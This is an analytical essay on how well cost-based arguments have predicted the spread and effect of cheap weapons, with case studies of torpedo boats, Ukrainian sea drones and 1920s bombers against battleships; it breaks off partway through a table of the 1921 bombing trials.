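# How well cost estimates have predicted disruptive weapons, and what that means for forecasts of AI misuse

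## What a cost argument for a weapon claims, and how to score it

A cost argument for a weapon is a short estimate used to infer, from a low price, that the weapon will work, spread or do harm on a large scale. Usually the argument is that the weapon costs little and its target costs a lot, so whoever buys the weapon in quantity should win, or at least make the target a poor thing to spend money on. Naval writers reasoned like this about torpedo boats and battleships in the 1880s, airmen about bombers between the world wars, and many commentators about drones since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Some forecasts of AI misuse now rely on a similar inference from the falling price of running a capable model.

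Governments act on these cost estimates. A navy that trusts one may stop building large ships, and a legislature may restrict a technology with many peaceful users. Even if the estimated price is correct, either could misjudge its consequences.

A cost argument for a weapon starts from the unit cost, the price of one weapon without its crew, launcher, training or support. Dividing a budget by the unit cost gives the number of weapons the budget would buy, and the last step is to infer damage from that number. William Mitchell, the American general who campaigned for air power in the 1920s, said that the price of one battleship would buy about a thousand bombers. A listener who accepted that price still had to decide whether a thousand bombers would sink the ship.

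Each step can fail in its own way. An early price may be for a prototype, or for a version without the parts that make the weapon useful in combat. Factory capacity limits how fast money can be turned into weapons, and Schuh (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of a Missile*, thinks most comparisons of missile and drone prices overlook this limit. Estimating damage from the number of weapons assumes that every weapon in the stockpile works and that the enemy doesn't adapt.

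### Cost per effect

A fuller estimate asks what it costs to destroy one target. Cost per effect is everything that one side spends, divided by the number of targets it actually destroys or harms. For a weapon that its user can fire only once, the formula is:

cost per effect = (unit cost + share of crew, launcher and support) / (chance of launching × chance of arriving × chance of hitting × chance of destroying)

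Each chance in the bottom line assumes success at the stage before it, so the chance of hitting applies only to weapons that reach the target. Suppose a weapon has a unit cost of 500 dollars, a 0.9 chance of launching, a 0.4 chance of reaching the target, a 0.5 chance of hitting it and a 0.5 chance of destroying what it hits. The four chances multiply to 0.09, which means about eleven launches for every target destroyed and a cost per effect of about 5,600 dollars. If each launch also needs 500 dollars of support, the cost per effect doubles.

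| Illustrative case | Spending per launch | Chance that a launch destroys a target | Cost per target destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon alone | $500 | 9% | about $5,600 |
| Weapon plus $500 of support | $1,000 | 9% | about $11,100 |
| Support unchanged, weapon at half price | $750 | 9% | about $8,300 |
| Support unchanged, weapon at full price, chance of arriving falls from 0.4 to 0.1 | $1,000 | 2.25% | about $44,400 |

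Halving the price of the weapon cuts the total cost by only a quarter, because support costs don't change. A countermeasure, meaning any change in equipment or tactics that makes a weapon less effective, can change the cost per effect far more. If jamming cuts the weapon's chance of arriving from 0.4 to 0.1, the cost per effect quadruples at the same weapon price.

These figures are averages, and a commander who has to destroy one particular bridge before a column crosses it cannot rely on an average. If each launch has an independent 0.09 chance of destroying the bridge, it takes 25 launches, or 25,000 dollars with support, to be 90 percent sure of success. The formula also leaves out damage short of destruction, repairs to targets, and weapons wasted on targets already destroyed.

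Mouton, Bartels and colleagues (2022), in *An Enterprise Cost-Effectiveness Approach to Decisionmaking*, treat cost per effect as ordinary cost-effectiveness analysis with a wider focus, so that planners can compare options across a whole force and not just within one mission. With that wider focus, deciding which supporting costs to count is harder than it looks. Schuh (2026), in *From Platform Costs to Campaign Effects*, would leave out sunk costs (money already spent), common costs that fall equally on every option, indirect costs that nobody can reliably assign to one system, and negligible costs, typically under 1 percent of the unit cost. Schuh would still count direct costs such as refuelling aircraft and sensors.

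The scheme suits its purpose of helping the Pentagon choose between forces it might field, but it works less well for cheap weapons. One percent of a $4.3 million naval interceptor is $43,000, while one percent of a $500 drone is $5, and almost every expense of crewing and supplying the drone is larger than that. A rich air force can also treat its airfields and operators as sunk costs, but a newcomer still has to pay for them, and they may be its largest expense.

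Schuh's main example is the 1991 Gulf War, where the F-117 stealth aircraft cost more than older fighters but was a cheaper way to hit targets. The older fighters needed escorts, jammers and other aircraft to suppress air defences on the way in. In the main text, a package of 41 non-stealth aircraft hit eight targets while 20 F-117s hit 28. A caption in the same paper gives the 41 aircraft a single target with three aimpoints. The non-stealth package used about seven times as many aircraft per target as the F-117s on the first count, and nearly sixty times as many on the second. The F-117 is ahead either way, but the size of its advantage depends on which count is used. Any figure for cost per effect depends on a similar choice about what to count as an effect.

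### The cost-exchange ratio

Cost per effect covers only one side's spending. The cost-exchange ratio divides what one side spends on a weapon or defence by what the other side spends on the thing it destroys. If the illustrative weapon, at 11,100 dollars per target with support, destroys vehicles worth 200,000 dollars each, the ratio is about 0.06. A ratio below one favours the side whose spending is the numerator. Headline comparisons tend to use the weapon's unit cost as the numerator, which here would give 0.0025 and overstate the attacker's advantage by a factor of about 22.

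Cold War analysts of missile defence often inverted the ratio, putting the attacker's cost on top, and compared the cost of one more warhead with the cost of offsetting it. Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, traces one such test, "cost-effective at the margin", which the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze set for missile defence in the 1980s. Critics of missile defence came to favour this test because an interceptor seemed unlikely ever to cost less than the missile it was meant to stop.

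The ratio also leaves out how much each side can afford. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Lasers, Railgun, and Gun-Launched Guided Projectile* (2019) calls the ratio unfavourable when a ship's interceptor costs more than the drone or missile it shoots down. A navy can accept that against an enemy with few drones, because the interceptor saves sailors and a very expensive ship, but the same ratio may become unaffordable against a country such as China, which can keep building drones. Wes Rumbaugh's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts*, published by CSIS, argues that the comparison can mislead in air defence because it omits the value of whatever the interceptor protects.

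### Five predictions in one

People who make a cost argument often combine several predictions, and one can be right about a weapon while another is wrong. Five are worth separating.

1. The weapon is feasible. Somebody can build a thing that does what the argument describes, at something like the stated price.
2. It is effective. In combat it destroys targets at a cost per effect near the one implied, including after the enemy has found countermeasures.
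3. Armed forces or other groups adopt it, which means that they use it regularly and in quantity. A demonstration or a small purchase does not count.
4. The adopters are the ones the argument named: poor states, say, or terrorists, or the weaker navy.
5. Adoption comes when the argument implied it would.

The items on the list don't imply one another. Forces have adopted weapons that did little and ignored weapons that worked. Many cost arguments also give no date and name no adopter, and should be scored "no prediction" on those points. Filling in the missing details after the fact makes a vague forecast look accurate.

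When a prediction fails, it helps to know which term of the formula was wrong, in which direction, and whether the error changed who adopted the weapon and when. If the true cost per effect is ten times the estimate but the target costs a thousand times the estimate, the weapon should still be worth buying. But if the weapon is less likely to arrive than estimated, and this raises the cost per effect above the target's value, it is not worth buying.

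### Why a low price does not settle adoption

Questions three to five depend on much besides price. The best-known explanation is in the political scientist Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), which separates two things anyone needs to adopt a military innovation. One is money, and the amount depends mostly on the cost per unit and on whether the hardware also has a civilian market. The other is organisational change, in recruitment, training, doctrine and sometimes in which officers hold the most prestige. In the doctoral work behind the book, also called *The diffusion of military power*, Horowitz argues that high unit costs slow adoption and favour states that are already rich, while heavy organisational demands can handicap the richest states and help smaller, more nimble rivals.

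Horowitz tested this on cases that differ in how much money and reorganisation they require, according to *Book Review* in the Yale Review of International Studies. Aircraft carriers require a great deal of both. Nuclear weapons require a lot of money but much less reorganisation, and battleships are in the middle on both. Suicide bombing costs almost nothing but demands a lot of the organisation. It is the closest of these to a purely cheap weapon, yet price explains very little of its spread. Al-Qaeda adopted it, while the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never did, though all three could have afforded it. *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of Horowitz's book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, gives the reasons: groups with many layers of decision-making find it harder to change tactics, the method uses up members with expertise, and the group has to find people willing to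 die.

The aircraft carrier is a similar case among rich states. Horowitz (2018) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that the British navy invented the carrier in 1918 but saw it mainly as a platform for aircraft that would spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned it into a mobile airfield. The Soviet Union tried for decades to operate carriers that way and failed. Railways, by contrast, spread in dense networks across many countries because merchants wanted to move goods quickly, so no army could keep a lasting lead in them.

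The theory has weaknesses. The Yale reviewer objects that Horowitz never quite defines organisational capacity, which invites the circular argument that a state had the capacity because it succeeded. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, in an exchange on the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, object that Horowitz measures a terrorist group's flexibility by its age, when its size would be a better guide. The theory also largely leaves out demand. North Korea was poor but built nuclear weapons because it badly wanted them. Scoring cost arguments, however, requires only the modest claim that price is one of several conditions for adoption, so a forecaster who knows only the price does not know who will adopt.

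The same two critics made the most direct case against cost arguments about drones. In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?*, Gilli and Gilli (2016) examined surveillance drones, uncrewed combat aircraft, and loitering munitions, which circle while looking for a target and destroy themselves when they strike it. They found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt such systems, and concluded that fears of drones spreading everywhere were "significantly exaggerated". Their reasons were that advanced weapons need laboratories, test sites and experience that a country cannot easily borrow from other industries, and that using them takes an organisation and infrastructure that the purchase price does not include.

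*Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2016), a summary of their study, reports that a single Reaper or Global Hawk, both large American drones, needs three to six hundred skilled people on the ground. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Global Hawk flew 3 percent of surveillance missions and helped to find and destroy 40 percent of Iraqi tanks, but it relied on satellites to carry its pictures, command centres to process them and jets to attack the targets. Israel had flown drones since the 1970s but, by Gilli and Gilli's account, learned to use them fully only after its poor showing against Hezbollah in 2006.

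This is good evidence about large drones, but weaker evidence about a small aircraft that one pilot can fly from a trench, because such an aircraft does not need the three to six hundred people. The paper was already circulating when Anderson (2014) discussed it in *Readings*, for the legal site Lawfare, well before small armed drones became widespread at the front in Ukraine. The organisational half of the argument has held up better. Western armed forces could easily have afforded small drones, but Kunertova writes in a paper for King's College London that they have largely gone without dedicated small-drone units, and that only the war in Ukraine has begun to soften their reluctance.

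### How well people have forecast military technology

Cost arguments are one kind of technology forecast, so the general record of such forecasts gives a baseline, though that record is thin. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods that extrapolate trends, screened the full text of 327 studies and found only 25 that met its criteria, which included testing the method on data held back from the forecast.

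The most careful scoring of military forecasts is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, two officials of the US Army Research Laboratory. They searched for works from 1990 to 2000 that described warfare in 2020 and excluded those with no clear date or too little technical detail. They kept five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a US Army study, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, and a novel by a serving intelligence officer. From these they drew 81 statements, including "A tank munition will be laser-guided" and a prediction that swarms of loitering munitions would be able to destroy numerous ground targets.

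Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), making 637 judgements. Where the graders disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about information, such as sensing, cyber warfare and command, averaged 0.87, and forecasts about physical things such as weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Forecasts about weapons that strike targets in direct view of the shooter scored lowest, at 0.50. Cost arguments mostly concern physical things. Kott and Perconti also review an older study by Albright, which found the same split in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. Albright's explanation was that computing and communications already showed steady trends of rising capability and falling cost, which forecasters could extend.

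The 0.76 figure covers only feasibility, the first question on the list above, and excludes price. A statement counted as true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had a prototype that had passed its qualifying tests, a company offered the system for sale, or some force was using it, even experimentally. Kott and Perconti deliberately left out adoption, on the grounds that it depends on politics and on whether a war breaks out.

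The success rate of forecasts depends heavily on how success is defined. Fye and coworkers, in a 2013 study that Kott and Perconti compare with their own, counted a forecast as successful only if the event missed the predicted year by no more than 30 percent of the forecast's length. For forecasts of more than ten years, the success rate was 14 percent, compared with 76 percent in Kott and Perconti's study. The two studies used different forecasts, which may explain part of the gap, but much of it probably comes from the test. This suggests that forecasters are far better at predicting what will exist than when.

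There are other reasons to discount the 0.76 a little. The list includes some easy predictions, such as "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield". The graders all worked for the US Army, and they judged in 2018 or earlier what would be true by 2020. The study covers only ground warfare and excludes nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. However, Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research succeeds" became an unqualified prediction, which lowered careful forecasters' scores. They consider their most serious limitation to be that they did not count false negatives, meaning technologies that appeared without anyone on the list having predicted them.

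O'Hanlon also graded his own forecasts in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018). In a companion paper, he described them as mostly correct, though some technologies had moved faster or slower than he expected. He judged that, of the areas he had covered, only robotics had undergone revolutionary change. His review does not independently confirm Kott and Perconti's assessment, since his book supplied more of their statements than any other source, and forecasters tend to grade themselves leniently. The robotics exception still matters, because that field produced the cheap drone.

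People can predict which machines will exist without knowing what those machines will achieve. *Grading the Pentagon's Joint Vision 2020*, a harsh opinion piece in The American Conservative, calls the Pentagon's 2000 blueprint for military supremacy naive and shortsighted. It criticizes the officers' understanding of war, not their list of technologies, so it doesn't contradict Kott and Perconti.

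### The weapons nobody remembers

Famous cases are a biased sample. People write histories of the torpedo boat and the bomber because those weapons entered service in large numbers and caused alarm. Cheap weapons that never got that far are recorded mostly in budgets and a few enthusiastic articles. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service described three new weapons for US warships, including a railgun, which fires projectiles using electric current instead of gunpowder. It said any one of the three might prove a "game changer", partly because they promised a much better cost-exchange ratio against missiles and drones. The Navy halted work on the railgun in 2021, and the Service's later report, *Navy Shipboard Lasers*, covers only lasers. Popular histories of cheap weapons will probably omit the railgun too.

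The well-known cases make feasibility look easier than it is, because weapons that fail the first question tend to be forgotten and nearly all the famous ones pass it. A second bias makes cost estimates look less accurate than they are, because writers retell confident predictions that failed dramatically as warnings and overlook dull estimates that were about right. Neither bias can be measured, so counting hits and misses among famous weapons cannot establish the odds that the next cost argument is correct. The cases are better evidence of which terms of the formula go wrong once a weapon exists and an enemy has begun to respond to it.

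## Torpedo boats against battleships, and sea drones since 2022

In the 1870s the self-propelled torpedo let a boat the size of a river launch threaten the largest ship afloat. The British engineer Robert Whitehead had developed the weapon at Fiume, in Austria-Hungary. It ran underwater on compressed air and exploded against the hull, below most of the armour. France took a close interest, since it had little money for ships and an army to rebuild after its defeat by Prussia in 1871. A group of French naval officers and journalists, known as the Jeune École or Young School, argued that a navy armed with torpedoes could stop trying to match Britain battleship for battleship.

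### Sixty boats for one battleship

The group's leader, Admiral Théophile Aube, set out the case in an 1882 article that IRSEM (2025), the French defence ministry's research institute, has reprinted. Aube put the price of a battleship at 15 to 24 million francs. A battleship combined heavy guns, a ram, torpedoes and speed in a single hull, and he thought a navy would do better to divide these functions among specialised vessels, as a factory divides work. He asked whether a battleship could survive a simultaneous attack by a ram, a fast vessel with one heavy gun and four torpedo boats. He also argued that a battleship took longer to build than a war was likely to last, so neither side could add any once the fighting started, while the number of small craft could grow "without limits".

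The journalist Gabriel Charmes, Aube's chief publicist, reduced all this to a slogan of sixty torpedo boats for the price of one battleship. At Aube's prices, that implies 250,000 to 400,000 francs a boat. According to Madsen (2021), in *French Torpedo Development before 1914*, Charmes thought the boats could strike enemy fleets and merchant shipping on their own, while Aube meant cruisers to attack British trade and the boats mainly to defend the coast. In his slogan, Charmes left out what Aube had conceded in 1882, that the value of small craft on the high seas was open to dispute. Aube had claimed a growing superiority for them only in calm water.

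Aube was navy minister from January 1886 to May 1887. *From a Prestige Fleet to the Jeune Ecole* (Canuel, 2018) describes how he at once stopped work on four battleships and submitted a programme of 16 cruisers, 100 ordinary torpedo boats, 20 larger ones to fight other torpedo boats, 50 small gunboats and three armoured ships to serve as floating bases. Much of the programme was never built. The navy built one of the fifty gunboats and named it after Charmes. It also hurriedly built a number of 35-metre torpedo boats, and two sank, one in bad weather in the Atlantic and the other in a calm Mediterranean. *The new French 115-Ft torpedo boats*, an 1892 report in the British trade journal *Engineering*, blamed neglect of stability. Aube's most lasting order was probably the *Gymnote*, an experimental submarine.

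### What the price left out

Aube tested the idea by sending torpedo boats from the Atlantic ports to Toulon in winter, then setting them against the battle squadron in the summer of 1886. IRSEM's editor takes the manoeuvres as proof that the boats were far too fragile to work for long offshore. Canuel more cautiously points out that the boats did get close enough to fire, but only after the organisers had arranged for the two sides to meet. Nobody learned whether boats could find a fleet by themselves, and the exercise barely tested the defences against them.

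Other navies had the same trouble. The essay that won the U.S. Naval Institute's prize in 1897 collects two decades of their reports. After its own manoeuvres in 1886, the British Admiralty decided that even the larger boats could not stand daily wear at sea, because rough weather exhausted the crews and the boiler tubes choked. In the French manoeuvres of 1891, the boats could not follow battleships at 12 knots in moderate weather, and they needed fresh supplies and a fresh crew every three or four days. One French admiral, however, reported that two boats had stayed with his squadron for six months with the same men, who got used to the conditions.

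Fuel also limited torpedo boats. The *Corsaire*, a French boat of 1892, carried 15 tons of coal, which the essayist estimated would last less than seven hours at full speed. At about 25 knots that is some 170 nautical miles, so the boat could go out and back at full speed only if its target was within about 85 miles of port. It could go much farther at lower speed, but speed was its main protection.

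Whitehead's early torpedo had an advertised range of about 400 metres in good conditions, Madsen reports, and early torpedoes were notorious for failing or missing. A boat making 20 knots that a searchlight caught at 2,000 metres needed about two and a half minutes to get within 400 metres. In the late 1870s and 1880s, navies gave their large ships revolving cannon and quick-firing guns to use during this approach, along with searchlights and steel nets to hang around the hull. The American essayist thought the guns alone had more than restored the balance in the defender's favour. The nets mostly protected ships at anchor. A British committee found in 1888 that ships could not carry them under way without losing efficiency and safety.

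Torpedoes improved too. The French model of 1892 could run more than 1,100 metres in a straight line, and the model of 1904 could reach 2,000 metres at 24 knots. From the mid-1890s, a small gyroscope kept the torpedo on course after launch. The essayist was impressed by the resulting accuracy against fixed targets but expected moving ships to remain difficult to hit.

The most effective countermeasure was another ship, the torpedo-boat destroyer. Britain first tried torpedo gunboats, such as the 550-ton *Rattlesnake* of 1886, but they were too slow to catch torpedo boats. In 1893 the shipbuilder Yarrow enlarged a torpedo boat to make the first destroyer, the *Havock*, which displaced 220 tons, made nearly 27 knots and carried four guns and three torpedo tubes. Because it could stay at sea in rough weather, it could also do the torpedo boat's own job better. Within a few years destroyers had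 grown to 300 tons, while some French torpedo boats of 1878 had displaced only 45. A navy that wanted torpedo craft able to work with a fleet now had to buy something several times larger, so Charmes's exchange rate no longer applied.

Informed officers still saw a use for the torpedo boat. The American essayist wanted the United States, which had 23 boats built or authorised, to build many more. Foreign navies by then had nearly two torpedo boats for every other warship, and the essayist thought they suited a long coast with sheltered inland waters. The agreed view was narrower than that of Charmes. After the 1894 manoeuvres, British officials concluded that torpedo boats should attack ships within their range that larger vessels had already found, and that a flotilla on its own was of "distinctly imperfect efficiency".

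The cost argument was therefore right that navies would adopt torpedo boats in quantity, but wrong about who would gain. Britain, the intended victim, ordered fifty or sixty of them in 1885 and 1886, partly to screen its own fleet against Russian boats, and then switched to destroyers. Britain also spent more on its navy. French agitation helped to set off the British building programme of 1884, and the Naval Defence Act of 1889 committed Britain to a fleet equal to the next two largest combined.

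The dispute over battleships and torpedo boats weakened the French navy for a generation. Twenty navy ministers held office between December 1887 and February 1906, and they disagreed about which to favour. The 1890 programme was a compromise of 24 battleships and 260 torpedo boats, more than French yards could deliver, yet it included no money for the tenders the boats needed to operate away from the coast. When Britain and France nearly went to war in 1898 over Fashoda, a post on the upper Nile, France backed down, knowing its navy was no match for Britain's. Camille Pelletan, a minister sympathetic to the Jeune École, was still cancelling large ships between 1902 and 1905. In 1914 France had four dreadnoughts, the new all-big-gun battleships, against Britain's 31 and Germany's 21. Canuel blames the quarrels of politicians and officers as much as the doctrine, which seems fair, since a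 steadier government could have built a few hundred boats for coastal defence without wrecking the rest of the programme.

### Torpedo attacks in war, 1877 to 1905

Small Russian boats made the first successful attack with self-propelled torpedoes during the 1877–78 war with Turkey. Torpedo craft had a fair number of successes over the next quarter-century, and nearly all the early successes were alike.

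| Attack | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzhou, 1884: two French boats | Chinese squadron at anchor | Sank the flagship |
| Caldera, Chile, 1891: two torpedo gunboats | Ironclad *Blanco Encalada* at anchor | Sank it |
| Brazil, 1894: a torpedo gunboat and smaller boats | Battleship *Aquidabã* at anchor | The gunboat hit it; the smaller boats did no damage |
| Weihaiwei, 1895: Japanese boats | Chinese fleet in harbour | Crippled a battleship and sank smaller ships |
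| Port Arthur, February 1904: ten Japanese destroyers | Russian squadron at anchor, not expecting war | Damaged two battleships and a cruiser |
| Yellow Sea, August 1904: Japanese destroyers and boats, at night | Russian fleet under way | Sank nothing |
| Tsushima, May 1905: Japanese destroyers and boats, at night | Russian fleet in retreat after a day of gunfire | Sank or fatally damaged two battleships and two armoured cruisers |

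The boats at Fuzhou carried spar torpedoes, which were explosive charges on long poles, rather than Whitehead's weapon. The Japanese attack on Port Arthur took the Russians completely by surprise, but they repaired all three damaged ships within months. Six months later, a much larger force fired dozens of torpedoes at moving ships whose crews were ready, to almost no effect. Torpedo craft had their most successful night of the period at Tsushima, but Japanese battleships had spent the afternoon breaking up the Russian fleet and wrecking many of the light guns that would have kept the boats away. Most naval officers took the battle as proof that the big gun decided wars at sea.

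Torpedoes did later sink battleships, but mostly from destroyers, submarines and aircraft rather than small boats. In May 1915 an Ottoman destroyer sank one British battleship off the Dardanelles, and a single German submarine sank two more there within three days. From 1940 aircraft sank battleships with torpedoes, first in harbour and then at sea. Small boats had one success of the kind Charmes had in mind. In June 1918 an Italian motor torpedo boat sank the Austro-Hungarian dreadnought *Szent István* under way in the Adriatic, a narrow sea where the boat's base was close by.

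*Net-centric before Its Time* (Dahl, 2005) suggests that enthusiasts of a new way of war risk being right too early. In *What does the French 'Jeune Ecole' theory teach us* (2025), Vallery-Radot, a French naval commander writing about drones, says much the same of Aube, who foresaw the importance of submarines and even of aircraft. This verdict is generous, because the 1880s argument rested on low cost, while the submarines and carrier aircraft that eventually threatened battle fleets were expensive and were bought mostly by strong navies.

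### Ukraine's uncrewed boats

Ukraine had almost no warships left soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. That autumn it began sending out uncrewed speedboats packed with explosives, which operators steered into ships using a camera and a satellite link. United24, the government's fundraising platform, asked donors for about $250,000 a boat and advertised each one as 5.5 metres long, with a range of 800 kilometres and a 200-kilogram warhead.

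The first large attack, on Sevastopol in October 2022, combined drone boats with aerial drones and damaged at least one minesweeper. Results were poor for some months afterwards. In the spring of 2023 floating barriers and gunfire stopped further attacks at the harbour entrance, and in May the intelligence ship *Ivan Khurs* got back to port after boats attacked it in open water north of the Bosphorus. The operators then improved, and in July 2023 boats damaged the Kerch bridge between Russia and Crimea. In August one badly holed the landing ship *Olenegorsky Gornyak* off Novorossiysk.

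Sea drones had their most successful period in early 2024, when in five weeks they sank the missile corvette *Ivanovets* (1 February), the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* (14 February) and the patrol ship *Sergey Kotov* (5 March), which had survived earlier attacks. Ukraine's military intelligence service carried out all three attacks and valued the *Ivanovets* at 60 to 70 million dollars. If it sent ten drones to sink that ship, they cost 2.5 million dollars, a cost-exchange ratio of about 0.04.

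That figure leaves out the failures, and Ukraine has not published how many boats it has launched. This may not matter much, because at $250,000 a boat, Ukraine would have had to use about 260 boats on each ship of that value before the boats cost more than the ship. The cost of the support is harder to estimate because much of it came from outside Ukraine, with an American company providing satellite communications and allies providing surveillance.

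Russia's countermeasures resembled those of the 1890s. Crews strung booms and nets across harbours, mounted more machine guns and kept a closer watch. Helicopters and fighters hunted the boats offshore, as destroyers had once hunted torpedo boats. Russia also moved most of its larger ships from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk in the autumn of 2023 and kept them in port more. Ukraine responded by putting anti-aircraft missiles on some boats, one of which shot down a helicopter on the last day of 2024. In May 2025 Ukraine said that its boats had shot down two Su-30 fighters as well. The boats also grew, as torpedo boats had, and the missiles and added size made them more expensive. The version that carried missiles against fighters was over seven metres long, and by late 2025 another model could carry two tonnes of explosive for 1,500 kilometres.

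No surface drone is publicly known to have sunk another Russian warship as large as the *Kotov* between March 2024 and the end of 2025. Ukraine turned partly to other targets. In November 2025 its sea drones hit two empty tankers off the Turkish coast that were on their way to load Russian oil, and insurers raised their rates for Black Sea voyages. Richild Grivel, a French advocate of commerce raiding in Aube's day, had predicted that higher insurance costs would do more damage than the raiders. In December Ukraine's security service claimed to have hit a submarine at Novorossiysk with an underwater drone, but Russia denied any damage.

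### How much of this vindicates Aube

Commentators have called Ukraine's campaign a revival of the Jeune École. The historian Peden, in *Naval History as Intellectual History*, notes that they have said the same of the Houthis in Yemen and of the Chinese and American navies, and sees this as a sign of confusion. Four forces with so little in common are unlikely to be following the same strategy. Comparing Ukraine's campaign with the Jeune École is still useful if done point by point.

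Removing the crew made the biggest difference. The boat no longer has to return, which roughly doubles its reach for the same fuel, and there is no crew to tire or get seasick. A British report of 1890 had found that the endurance of the crew, and above all of the commander, limited a torpedo boat's radius more than its coal did. Because the boat can be steered until impact, it also avoids the old problem of hitting a moving ship with a weapon that can only run straight. Uncrewed boats therefore improved the chances of arriving and of hitting, both of which Charmes had badly misjudged, at a low unit cost.

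Both improvements depend on the link to the operator. In 2022 a group of Ukrainian boats heading for Crimea lost contact because Starlink, the satellite network run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, did not cover the area, and Musk refused a request to switch it on there. The boats also depend on others to find their targets, as the British concluded about torpedo boats in 1894. Ukraine uses satellites, aircraft and agents on shore where navies once used scouting ships.

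Geography helped too. Sevastopol is only about 300 kilometres from Odesa, and the Black Sea has a single exit, which Turkey closed to both countries' warships in 2022. Russia could not replace lost ships from its other fleets, so each sinking was worth more than the ship's price. Vallery-Radot warns that lessons from enclosed seas like this one are only partly conclusive. Events in the Red Sea support this warning. Houthi forces used an uncrewed boat to help sink the merchant ship *Tutor* in 2024, but American destroyers in the same waters, which were alert and well armed, were not hit.

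Missiles also did much of the damage to Russia's fleet in the Black Sea. Two anti-ship missiles sank the cruiser *Moskva*, the fleet's flagship and the largest ship it lost, in April 2022, six months before the first big boat attack. In September 2023, missiles wrecked a landing ship and a submarine in dry dock and hit the fleet's headquarters, just before most of the larger ships left Sevastopol. The boats made it more dangerous for Russian ships to patrol beyond the reach of shore batteries, while the missiles made it unsafe to stay behind the booms in Sevastopol, where the boats had struggled to reach them.

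Together the two weapons loosened a blockade. Russia withdrew from an agreement on grain exports in July 2023, and within weeks Ukraine opened its own shipping route along the western coast of the Black Sea, which Russian warships could no longer close. Aube predicted a similar result in 1882, when he wrote that swarms of small craft in coastal waters would push a blockading squadron out to sea. Ukraine did not win control of the Black Sea, though, and Russian ships kept launching cruise missiles from its eastern side.

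As with torpedo boats, the stronger navy has copied the weapon. In August 2025 a Russian sea drone sank the Ukrainian reconnaissance ship *Simferopol* at the mouth of the Danube.

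## Bombers against battleships, 1921 to 1945

By 1921 battleships had survived the torpedo boat, with the help of destroyers, but they faced a second cheap rival, the bomber. William Mitchell, assistant chief of the US Army's Air Service, wanted an independent air force, and to get one he needed a funded mission. Coastal defence, which belonged largely to the Navy, was the obvious choice. While the Italian general Giulio Douhet argued for bombing cities, Mitchell promised to sink a battleship.

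### Where the thousand bombers came from

Mitchell made his best-known cost claim to a House subcommittee early in 1921. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Spirit of Billy Mitchell* (1996) quotes him as saying that a thousand bombers could be "built and operated for about the price of one battleship".

His own book of the same year, *Our Air Force* (Mitchell, 1921), does not support that number. It put a bomber with all its accessories at about $80,000 and a battleship at about $45 million, so the price of one battleship would have bought roughly 560 bombers. To buy a thousand, each bomber could cost no more than $45,000, including operating costs. Mitchell expected mass production to cut aircraft prices to about a quarter of what the Army was paying for experimental types. If that had held for the $80,000 bomber, the price of one battleship would have bought over two thousand. A slogan of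 the time compared a $30,000 aeroplane with a $40 million battleship, a ratio of about 1,300.

So the thousand was a round number between the ratio at current prices and the ratio at hoped-for prices. The lower ratio was still roughly right in the Second World War, when a B-17 bomber cost the United States about $240,000 and an Iowa-class battleship about $100 million, or some 420 bombers per battleship. Even a twofold error in the unit cost would hardly matter if a few dozen bombers could sink a battleship.

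A more important problem is that Mitchell's comparison left out the other aircraft he wanted alongside the bombers. In the same book, he insisted that day bombers could not survive without fighters. He described a French squadron of twelve bombers and three heavily armed escorts that missed its rendezvous in 1918, met German fighters alone and lost ten of its fifteen aircraft. He therefore wanted the main striking force to be 60 percent fighters, 20 percent bombers and 20 percent low-flying attack aircraft. In those proportions, a thousand bombers would come with four thousand other aircraft, which the price he gave Congress did not include.

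Mitchell also wrote that a single 1,000-pound bomb landing in the water within 60 feet of a battleship would badly damage it, and that a bomb on the deck would disable or sink it. Elsewhere in the book he conceded that the armoured battleship was the only thing at sea that would be hard for aircraft to destroy, and blamed this on a lack of experiments.

### The trials of 1921

Aircraft sank no battleships in the First World War, so there was little evidence of what bombs could do to one. The German battle cruiser *Goeben* spent six days aground near the Dardanelles while enemy aircraft dropped about 270 bombs at it. Three or four hit, and the ship steamed away at 15 knots. Late in 1920 the US Navy dropped sand-filled dummies on the old battleship *Indiana* and set off explosives where they had landed. The officer in charge of gunnery concluded that bombs would probably not destroy a modern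 battleship. Correll reports in *Billy Mitchell and the Battleships* (2008) that the Navy had assumed only 11 percent of bombs would hit, when other evidence pointed to about 40 percent.

Germany's surrendered warships provided better targets. The Allies had divided them up on condition that the new owners destroy or disarm them by August 1921. The Navy invited the Army to help bomb the American share off the Virginia coast that summer.

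The Navy wanted to learn what each size of bomb did to each type of ship, so it planned to start with small bombs, stop the bombing at intervals and send inspectors aboard. Mitchell wanted to sink the ships as fast as possible. Captain Alfred Johnson, who directed the air operations, recalls in *The Naval Bombing Experiments Off the Virginia Capes* that the Army accepted the Navy's plan after winning one change, the right to score two hits with its 2,000-pound bombs. Mitchell also proposed an attack with live torpedoes, but the planners turned it down because the experiments were meant to test bombs.

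Correll thinks the Navy made the rules as hard as it could for Mitchell, especially by anchoring the targets some 75 miles from his airfield. Johnson says the Navy chose the site because it was an established exercise ground, clear of shipping lanes, shallow enough to anchor in and deep enough that wrecks would not endanger other ships. Both accounts could be true. Either way, 75 miles was a short distance by the standards of naval war.

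| Date | Target | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 June | German submarine *U-117* | 12 bombs from Navy aircraft | Sank |
| 29 June | Old US battleship *Iowa*, under radio control | 80 dummy bombs from Navy aircraft | 2 direct hits |
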